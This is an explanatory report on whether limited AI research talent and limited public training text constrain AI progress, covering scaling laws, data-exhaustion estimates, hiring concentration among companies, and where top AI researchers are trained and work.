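# Scarce researchers and scarce training data as limits on AI progress

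## Why people and data might limit AI progress

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of writing. The best ones now also write software and carry out long tasks. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on such models. Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the best capability of the day, release better ones every few months. How long they can keep doing so depends on the resources available for building them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 credits recent advances to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

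Factories can increase computing power by making more chips. Algorithms come from researchers, and datasets come mostly from what people have written over the years. It is much less clear whether anyone can increase the supply of gifted researchers or good writing.

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI researchers in the United States and got more than 500 responses. Respondents were more concerned about talent and data than about access to computing power. But the questions were about their own projects, in universities as well as companies, and the field as a whole may face different limits.

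### How labs train a language model

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the rule of thumb that one token corresponds to 0.8 English words, so a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens.

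The model is a list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it predicts the next token from the ones it has read. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and traditionally by far the largest. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The average error, called the loss, falls as training goes on, and a model with a lower loss tends to be better at many tasks besides predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that the great strengths of pretraining are that it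 uses so much data and that nobody has to think hard about which data to use.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers, give it feedback, and let it practise on tasks that a program can score automatically (reinforcement learning). According to Epoch AI's table of models, DeepSeek-V3 went through 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining before its developers moved on to examples and reinforcement learning. The International AI Safety Report found that improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Sutskever had heard talk on Twitter that some companies already use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

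Labs measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a simple way to estimate it. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Hence:

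compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's table. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those parameters.

### Why data must grow with compute

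A lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. The formula above allows any combination of size and data with the same product. Researchers find the combination with the lowest loss by experiment and summarize the results in a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models. They estimated that with ten times the compute, developers should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. If that had held up, a shortage of text would be a remote worry, since even a hundredfold increase in compute would require only about 3.5 times the data.

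It did not hold up. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They traced part of the disagreement to a technical choice. Training programs make large adjustments to the parameters early on and smaller ones towards the end, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for every run, whatever its length. Errors measured partway through such a run made training on less text look worse than it was, and this helped tilt the result towards enlarging models faster than datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the timetable to the length of the run and fitted their results with

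loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for having too small a model, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term with D is the penalty for having read too little. The fitted exponents α and β came out close to each other, and when they are equal the best use of extra compute raises parameters and tokens at the same rate, each as the square root of compute. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave nearly the same answer.

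To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's existing model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, while Gopher answered 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one comparison at large scale. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have since confirmed that data and model size should grow at about the same rate.

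Chinchilla read 20 tokens for each parameter, and 20 to 1 became the usual shorthand for compute-optimal training, the split between model size and data that gives the lowest error for a given amount of compute. Putting the ratio into the compute formula gives the demand for text directly. If tokens = 20 × parameters, then compute = 6 × tokens² / 20, and so

tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A lab that used this much compute for compute-optimal pretraining would need about 41 trillion tokens. The table compares this with runs a hundred times smaller and a hundred times larger.

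| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 33 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion | 330 trillion |

The compute-optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute increases a hundredfold in less than three years, and the compute-optimal amount of text grows by a factor of about 2.2 each year.

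The ratio of 20 is a convention, and the best ratio varies with the dataset, the design of the model and the amount of compute. *On AI Scaling*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the best ratio for Llama 3.1 at 37, and at around 220 for a hypothetical version that used only one in 32 of its expert components at a time. Labs also sometimes overtrain models on purpose, which means using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 214 tokens per parameter. At 200 to 1, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 129 trillion tokens, instead of 41 trillion at 20 to 1. So the formula, if anything, understates how much text a lab would like to have.

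### Expensive, scarce and binding

People discussing limits on AI often fail to distinguish between an input that is too expensive, one that is too scarce, and the one that is holding back everything else.

Compute is expensive, but expense alone stops only those who cannot pay. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

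An input is scarce if buyers cannot get as much as they want at the going price, because supply responds slowly or not at all. AI chips are both expensive and scarce, since they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply. Public text can be cheap and still run out. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that leading labs spent far more on compute than on data, yet the amount of text in the world is finite.

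An input is a binding constraint when more of it would speed progress but more of the other inputs would do little. Suppose a lab has used all the text it can find, so D is fixed. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, enlarging the model keeps shrinking the penalty for small size towards zero, but the penalty for too little data stays the same and eventually makes up nearly all of the avoidable error. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, bigger models alone could still bring gains equivalent to those from about another hundredfold of compute-optimal scaling before progress flattened out. Such constraints tighten gradually and need not start to bind at a particular moment.

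Whether an input limits AI progress depends on how scarce the other inputs are. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030. Electric power allowed between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and chip production allowed somewhat more. Data allowed between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP, a range too wide to be very informative. The fourth limit, unavoidable delays within the computation, was less restrictive. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first. The comparison leaves out researchers, and it is hard to see how it could include them, since a researcher has no obvious equivalent in FLOP.

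The bottleneck can also change over time. Sutskever told Patel that compute was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when some people had good ideas but lacked the computers to show that they worked. He thinks researchers now have enough compute to test most ideas, and that the field has "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

Enormous salaries are fair evidence that the researchers who earn them are scarce. They are weak evidence that one more such researcher would speed up the whole field, because a lab may pay just as much to hire someone away from a rival.

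### The talent argument

The case that people limit AI progress has four premises:

1. Advances at the frontier depend on a small group of researchers.
2. That group grows slowly.
3. A few employers and countries hold most of it.
4. Neither compute, nor other engineers, nor AI can replace its members.

Therefore the supply of top researchers limits the pace of AI progress.

Investors and executives have made versions of the argument that scarce researchers limit AI progress. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* calls talent "the new bottleneck" now that compute is more abundant. In August 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies bidding for researchers are betting that only a handful of algorithmic ideas are needed to get from today's systems to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that a "medium-sized handful of people" can find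 them (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*).

Altman did not fully share that view. He guessed that many thousands of people could do such work, and probably tens or hundreds of thousands. Much depends on whether "small group" means the people who have already made a major advance at a frontier lab or everyone who could make one if given the chance. The first group may be tiny and the second large. The claim that supply grows slowly fits the first group much better.

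Concentration affects AI progress less directly. If three companies employ most of the best researchers, that changes who makes the advances, but the number of researchers stays the same. It slows overall progress only if it wastes their talent or keeps ideas from spreading.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing can replace these researchers. A small, slow-growing group would not slow AI progress if a lab could get the same results by running more experiments, training ordinary engineers, or giving the work to AI systems.

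### The data argument

The case that text limits AI progress also has four premises:

1. Scaling needs ever more text.
2. The stock of good public text is nearly fixed.
3. Repeating the same text soon stops helping.
4. Nothing else teaches a model as well.

Therefore scaling slows.

The square-root formula implies that labs will need more text as long as they keep enlarging their pretraining runs in the compute-optimal way. The claim that the stock of text is fixed is an empirical one. In the full version of their study, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the text on the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10% a year, while the datasets used for training had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At those rates, training datasets must soon become as large as the stock of available text, and the study projected that this would happen between 2026 and 2032.

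A lab that runs out of fresh text can train on the same text again. Each full pass over a dataset is called an epoch, so a model trained for four epochs on 10 trillion unique tokens has seen 40 trillion tokens in total. The argument that data will limit progress holds only if later passes are worth much less than fresh text and the alternatives are poor. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues had reasons to think the alternatives were poor. Text written by AI models had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, scientific data such as astronomical records had not proved useful for training language models, and private messages raised legal problems and were scattered across rival platforms.

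The data argument has a narrower conclusion than the talent argument, because it concerns the scaling of pretraining, and models can improve in other ways. Villalobos and colleagues thought that sustaining progress beyond 2030 would take new techniques, which they expected researchers to find. Sutskever, who called pretraining data "very clearly finite", similarly concluded that the field has to go back to research. A shortage of text makes good new ideas more valuable, along with the people who might have them. But if such ideas turn out to be easy to find, one of them may well provide a substitute for text.

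## How many top AI researchers there are and how few employers hold them

The talent argument assumes that advances depend on a small group of researchers and that most of them work for a few employers. Testing either claim requires defining the group. Analysts do this in four main ways: by papers at leading conferences, citations, job profiles, and employment at a frontier lab. Their counts range from a few thousand people to more than a million.

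### Conference authors and citation rankings

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and many consider NeurIPS the best. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), by the think tank MacroPolo, therefore used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 to represent the top of the field. It described NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers.

NeurIPS accepts between a fifth and a quarter of the papers it receives, so everyone who publishes there has had at least one paper accepted when most were rejected. But reviewers judge papers rather than individual researchers, so counting authors gives a doctoral student who ran a few of the experiments as much weight as the person who had the idea, and it leaves out anyone who submitted nothing.

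The pool also grows whenever the conference does. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019. Assuming four authors per paper and counting people with several papers only once, that is roughly 5,000 authors. In 2025 it accepted more than 5,000 papers. The number of people capable of a major advance probably did not more than triple in those six years.

MacroPolo mostly wanted to compare countries, and 675 authors are enough for that. If half the sample worked in one country, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, or somewhat more because co-authors often work in the same place. The sample is much too small to compare employers. A lab with 1% of all NeurIPS authors would have about seven people in the sample, and chance alone could easily make that four or ten.

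Citation rankings are more selective. An analyst counts how often other papers cite each researcher and keeps the top hundred or thousand, so the analyst chooses the size of the pool. Citations take years to build up, which favours older researchers, and every co-author of a famous paper gets credit for it. According to research reviewed in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), papers with company authors, with or without academic co-authors, are at the top of the citation rankings. Companies will therefore tend to look stronger in a citation ranking than in a plain count of papers.

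### Job profiles

Most people who work on AI never publish at NeurIPS. Researchers find them through online professional profiles, which the data company Revelio Labs compiles into employment histories. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses more than 460 million of these job records (one person can have many) from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers among over 16,000 US companies. Counts based on US job records reach about 1.2 million AI workers.

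A pool this large includes many people who are not top researchers. The usual way to identify AI jobs is to search titles and descriptions for keywords. One list has 213 terms, which cover robotics, hardware and automation products as well as machine learning. A job counts if it matches just one of them, so an engineer who installs automation software at a factory could be included.

The same method can miss people at the very top. OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff". If a profile with that title has no job description, a keyword search finds no mention of AI and counts the job as non-AI work. The method also misses people who have no online profile, and profiles may cover some countries and industries much better than others.

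interface's *Global AI Talent Distribution* deals with the breadth of the pool by dividing it. interface, a European think tank, sorts the people in Revelio Labs' data into three tiers and ranks countries and metropolitan areas on each tier separately, or on all of them together. A place can rank differently depending on the tier, and differently again per head of population.

### The staff of frontier labs

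Researchers at frontier labs often do not publish their most valuable work because rivals would use it, so a count of paper authors leaves out many of the people behind the leading models. In a 2024 dispute with Elon Musk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that research qualifies as science only once it is available for others to check and reproduce. Much of the work behind the leading models does not meet that standard.

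Anthropic had around 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by year's end, according to a Financial Times report that Tetley (2026) summarized. Both companies were much smaller a few years earlier. The table combines these figures with older ones from The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* and from IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026).

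| Date | Anthropic employees | OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | fewer than 1,000 | |
| March 2026 | | about 4,500 |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 | |

These totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and neither company's figure separates out the researchers. If a third of the employees did research, which is only a guess, the two companies would have about 3,300 researchers between them.

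Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are harder to count, because they belong to much larger companies and people move between divisions. Meta's AI division was large enough to lay off more than 600 people in October 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. Author lists on technical reports give a rough idea of some teams' size. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people, while DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 lists about 200. Some of this gap must come from different habits of giving credit, but a team of a few hundred can evidently build a strong model. Solid totals are harder to find for xAI and for Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2.

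The growth in the table casts doubt on the claim that the group of top researchers grows slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from 460 employees to nearly 10,000 in about three and a half years. Even if most of the newcomers do no research, the number of researchers must have risen many times over. The labs hired them from universities and other companies, so there must have been far more employable researchers outside the two labs in 2023 than inside them. This fits Sam Altman's guess that many thousands of people could do such work. Headcounts don't measure ability, though, and the first few hundred employees may have been much better than those who followed. In that case, the group of top researchers has grown far less than the workforce.

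### Half the researchers or 0.4% of them

Talent concentration is the share of a defined pool of researchers held by a few employers or countries:

concentration = researchers at the chosen employers / all researchers in the pool

The share of top researchers who work at a few companies depends heavily on who is counted in the pool. Suppose, with invented figures, that the frontier labs employ 5,000 researchers. That is half the pool if it includes only the 10,000 people in the world who do work of that kind, but about 0.4% if it includes all 1.2 million AI workers. A claim that a few companies hold most of the talent therefore means little without a definition of the pool.

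The narrower pool is more relevant to the talent argument, which is about the people behind advances at the frontier. But a narrow definition can easily be circular. Defining top researchers as the people who work at top labs guarantees that top labs employ all of them. The definition has to rest on something other than the employer, such as published work, which brings back the problem of researchers who do not publish.

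Counting only published authors can greatly understate the labs' share of top researchers. Suppose a conference has 10,000 authors, 1,000 of them from frontier labs, and the labs employ another 4,000 equally good researchers who published nothing that year. The conference data would put the labs' share at 10%. Including the missing 4,000 raises it to 5,000 out of 14,000, or about 36%. If labs publish less over time, a measure based on authors can show concentration falling while it is actually rising.

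### From universities to companies

Universities train nearly all of these researchers but now keep only a minority of them. Houssard cites Ahmed and colleagues' finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. By comparison, a study of synthetic biology, a field with strong commercial ties, found that one highly industrialized laboratory sent 40% of its PhD students to companies. Established academics are leaving too. Houssard also cites Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that a growing number of researchers are switching from universities to companies. Companies can offer computing power and private datasets that universities lack, and in 2023 they produced the ten largest models.

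Purely academic teams still dominate AI publishing. Houssard found this by taking about 9,250 papers from Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to the software behind them, and looking up where their authors worked. The papers covered computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Company researchers appeared mostly in mixed teams with academics, and these teams had more success with both their papers and their code.

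The two findings are compatible partly because doctoral students write many papers and count as academics until they leave. Researchers who join a company may also stop publishing, or publish only their less sensitive work, and Papers with Code would not show this because it listed only public work. The 70% figure is therefore better evidence than paper authorship of where new researchers end up.

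However, "industry" includes banks, carmakers and retailers as well as frontier labs, and the 70% figure doesn't show how the graduates are distributed among them. If thousands of companies each hired a few, most graduates would still go to industry, but no employer would have a dominant share.

### Moves between firms

The most detailed evidence on how AI workers spread across companies comes from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They took Revelio Labs' database of about 535 million employment records in 58 countries, kept the companies listed on stock exchanges in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and used the list of 213 keywords to label each job as AI or non-AI. They recorded a move whenever someone's next job was at a different company, and counted it as an AI move if the job the person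 left was an AI job, whatever the new one was. They built one network of AI moves and another of all other moves for each region and year from 2010 to 2022.

Hiring of AI workers became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers from other companies made 55.8% of all such hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company hires the same number and approaches 1 when a single company hires everybody, rose from 0.602 to 0.785.

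Hiring data give only limited support to the claim that a few employers hold most of the AI talent. Even in 2022, AI hiring was less concentrated than non-AI hiring, in which the top tenth of companies made about 83% of the hires throughout the period. The top tenth is also a large group, since the US network for AI workers had 2,255 firms in 2022, and a tenth of that is more than 200.

Some of the rise in the Gini coefficient may come from the growth of AI employment. When AI job moves are rare, most companies that hire anyone hire one or two people, so the numbers look fairly equal. As moves become common, large employers can hire more people than the others. This would raise the coefficient even if companies' relative ability to attract AI workers stayed the same.

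Li and colleagues also tested whether companies that had hired many AI workers found it easier to hire more. They modeled a company's rate of new hires as proportional to k^α, where k is the number of people it has already hired through such moves. If α is above 1, the larger recruiter's advantage keeps growing. For AI workers in the United States, α was 1.046, which means that a company with ten times as many past hires attracts about 11 times as many new ones. For other US workers, α was 0.965, which means about nine times as many. The difference is modest in any one round of hiring, but it can add up over the years. It may reflect lasting differences in how attractive companies are, rather than any benefit from the earlier hires themselves.

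A few companies could still have held the top positions for the whole period. To check, Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires many people from other high-scoring companies. The team called the top tenth of companies in each region the core and counted how many stayed in it from one year to the next.

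| | United States | Europe | Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, AI workers | 1.046 | 1.035 | 1.239 |
| α, other workers | 0.965 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| Core companies that stay in the core each year, AI workers | 72.6% | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Core companies that stay in the core each year, other workers | 90.5% | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Other companies that enter the core each year, AI workers | 3.6% | 4.1% | 7.4% |
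| Other companies that enter the core each year, other workers | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

In an average year, more than a quarter of the companies in the US core for AI workers dropped out of it, compared with less than a tenth of those in the core for other workers. Li and colleagues conclude that a small group of companies can take a growing share of talent even as its members change. Fewer job moves involve AI workers than other workers, so a handful of hires can shift a company's rank. Chance therefore probably explains part of the turnover, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

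Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the US ranking in 2022, and JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were also in the top ten. Those last three employ many people who apply AI to banking, retail and cars, but they do not train frontier models. The ranking therefore covers a very different group from the researchers in the talent argument.

A more serious problem for that argument is that the study covers only listed companies. It therefore leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout the period, along with every other start-up and every university. A researcher's move from Google to OpenAI in 2020 would not be recorded. The period also ends in 2022, just as ChatGPT came out and before most of the hiring at the two labs. The study is good evidence that AI hiring became more concentrated among large established companies, but it can hardly show whether frontier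 labs employ most of the researchers who matter to them.

It does offer some evidence that investors value a company's place in these networks. When a company's PageRank score rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), its market value including debt was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for its assets and workforce size. The link with earnings was weaker. Li and colleagues accept that something else may explain the results, since a company with improving prospects will attract both workers and investors.

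People who move between companies take what they know with them, which also affects how much concentration matters. Wang and colleagues found that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had invested in AI. After adjusting for the number of workers, this benefit was two to three times as large as the equivalent for traditional information technology. The gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked at firms with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, while hires from other firms brought little. These results concern companies that use AI, and frontier labs may differ. If the results also hold there, and researchers keep changing jobs, concentration does less to keep ideas inside a few labs than the low rate of publication suggests.

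## Which countries top AI researchers come from and work in

Kaiming He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate in Hong Kong. He then joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the paper that is now the most cited of the century. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, according to a profile in 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Analysts would count him as Chinese or American depending on whether they sort researchers by first degree or by workplace.

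AI researchers can be counted by where they took their first degree, where they did graduate study, or where they work now, and headlines about an AI talent race often merge the three. Researchers' nationality is usually inferred from their first degree, because public profiles rarely give it. This works for most people, since only 8% of bachelor's students in OECD countries study abroad, according to figures in Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026). But Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who grew up in Sichuan, counts as American because she took her first degree at Princeton. Likewise, anyone with a first degree from China counts as "Chinese-trained", even after ten years of study and work in California.

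### NeurIPS authors from 2019 to 2025

In MacroPolo's sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors, 20% had a first degree from the United States, but 59% worked there. Much of the difference is due to graduate schools. MacroPolo found that most foreign researchers at US institutions first came to the country for graduate study. Of the Chinese-trained researchers who did graduate work in the United States, 88% stayed and 10% went back to China.

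MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the count for NeurIPS 2022. That year, 42% of top researchers worked outside the country of their first degree, down from 55% in 2019 (the original report put it at 53%). Nearly all Indian-trained researchers worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. China contributed more to the overall decline because it now trained almost half of the researchers and kept more of them.

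MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two other groups have since applied its method to that year's NeurIPS conference. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* used a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covered 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang took career histories from the profiles that researchers fill in on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

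| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (4,000 authors) | 2025 (10,280 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% | 57% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | about 18% | 12% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 32% | 34% |
| Chinese-trained researchers who work in China | 34% | 58% | 68% | 69% |

In both 2025 counts, more top AI researchers work in China than in the United States. The counts differ by four percentage points on China's share, and chance could explain some of that gap because the smaller sample has only 600 papers. The larger sample seems to include only people whose whole career Ma and Yang could trace, and those people may not be typical.

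The size of the American decline also depends on which 2022 figures are used, and ranges from 8 to 12 points over three years. The 2022 workplace shares in the table come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), while the Carnegie Endowment puts them at 46% for the United States and 27% for China.

The American share of NeurIPS authors has fallen, but the number working in the United States appears to have grown. If NeurIPS 2019 had about 5,000 authors, the number working in the United States rose from roughly 3,000 that year to about 8,800 in 2025, and the number in China rose from about 550 to more than 10,000. Much of this growth comes from the conference accepting more papers, but there is no sign that the American research workforce is shrinking.

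The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures count people who moved at any time in their careers, not just that year. They almost exactly equal the number of sampled researchers who work in each country minus the number who earned their first degree there. The ratio of 30 to 1 between Chinese-trained researchers in the United States and American-trained researchers in China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022, also includes moves made at any time.

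China's rise comes almost entirely from people it trained itself. If Chinese-trained researchers make up 57% of the total and 69% of them work in China, they account for about 39 percentage points of the 41% of researchers who work there. That leaves perhaps one in thirty researchers in China with a first degree from elsewhere. China has tried to recruit more from abroad with a visa for scientists and generous research grants, but with little success so far, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

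Counts of conference papers probably overstate China's standing. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies are more willing to publish, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive labs. Google ranked first among employers in the 2022 data but has since fallen behind Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. It may have fallen partly because it publishes less.

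### The 100 researchers who were in America in 2019

Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the original MacroPolo study, and Sophie Zhuang asked whether Chinese-trained researchers were leaving the United States. Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, exactly 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at a US institution at the time. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of these 100 was in 2025.

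They found that 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven technology giants, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three of the 87 had founded start-ups.

If these 100 people are a fair sample of all such researchers, the true share who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%. That is enough to rule out a mass departure, and losing 13 people in six years is a little over 2% a year. Sheehan and Zhuang note that around 90% of Chinese students who came for doctorates have historically stayed long term, but a sample of 100 is too small to detect a drop from that rate to, say, 85%.

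Ten people are too few to generalize about who returns. Two of them founded start-ups, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin, who did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, went back and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He counts as only one researcher in a hundred in a departure rate, which understates how much his return mattered to Chinese AI.

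The study also follows only people who had already settled in the United States by 2019. The Economist looked instead at Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from any foreign country. The share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The two results are consistent if established researchers mostly stay while recent graduates return more often. Some of the returning graduates will have studied in places such as Britain or Singapore, so the 28% does not measure how many leave America.

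### A fall of 89% in what?

The summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States is 89% below its 2017 level, after falling 80% in the last year.

The chapter behind the summary measures net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, rather than arrivals alone. Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals change little. In an invented example, 5,000 researchers arrive one year and 3,500 leave, for a net gain of 1,500. The next year, arrivals fall to 4,400 and departures rise to 4,100, so the net gain drops by 80%, to 300, although arrivals fell by only 12%.

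In data from the company Zeki, the net flow of AI researchers into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was down to 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month rolling averages, apparently of monthly counts. If so, the country had a net gain of about 3,900 researchers in 2022 and about 310 in 2025. The 2025 gain was a little over 0.1% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in the United States, by far the most of any country it covers.

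Zeki's pool is very broad. Digital Science, another data company, counts only 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网. Zeki also identifies talent outside China, so it is doubtful how well its data capture moves from China, which trains most top researchers. People may also take months to update a profile or publish under a new affiliation, so the latest year's figures are the most likely to need revising.

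Other data suggest a milder slowdown. The consulting firm BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) found that international moves by AI workers fell by 12% worldwide in 2025, and that the United States extended its lead in attracting highly skilled people in general. The net flow that Stanford reports probably did fall, but the 80% figure is a poor guide to how many fewer researchers are arriving.

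### Engineers and the flow to Europe

Interface studied 1.6 million people in technical AI jobs, a much broader group than conference authors, and compared profiles from April 2024 and September 2025. In that time the Chinese-trained share of the US AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, while the Indian-trained share rose from 15.6% to 19.0%. The Chinese-trained share also fell in France and Singapore.

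The number of Chinese-trained AI workers in the United States could have held steady only if the country's whole AI workforce had grown by 38% in 17 months. People adding AI to their job descriptions could account for some of that growth, but it seems likely that the number of Chinese-trained workers fell. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment found that the Chinese-trained share of NeurIPS authors in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The most accomplished Chinese-trained researchers may be staying while the larger group of Chinese-trained engineers shrinks.

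Europe now trains a larger share of its own AI workers. The share of Germany's AI workforce with a first degree from Germany rose from 46% to 49.8% between the two dates, and Finland's equivalent share rose from 50.2% to 59.1%. Germany has over 17,000 people in interface's top tier of AI researchers and engineers, and the Netherlands has the most per head in the EU. However, among conference authors, Europe keeps only 60% of the researchers it trains, compared with 77% for South Korea and 89% for the United States.

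Interface also reports that more AI talent now moves from the United States to Europe than the other way. The underlying analysis, Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine*, covers technology workers in general and describes the flow as having "slightly reversed" while fewer people moved overall. A weak American job market for software engineers could produce the same pattern even if where AI researchers want to live hasn't changed.

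### Visas and travel

A foreign student who wants a research career in the United States typically needs a student visa, then permission to work after graduating, then an employer-sponsored work visa. The Trump administration has moved to make each step harder.

In September 2025 the US government announced an additional $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main employer-sponsored route for technical workers. A year later Stan reported a proposed rule that would set a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas. According to 虎嗅网's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a $100,000 charge for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work for one to three years after their degree. Graduates would pay $70,000 at the start and $30,000 later.

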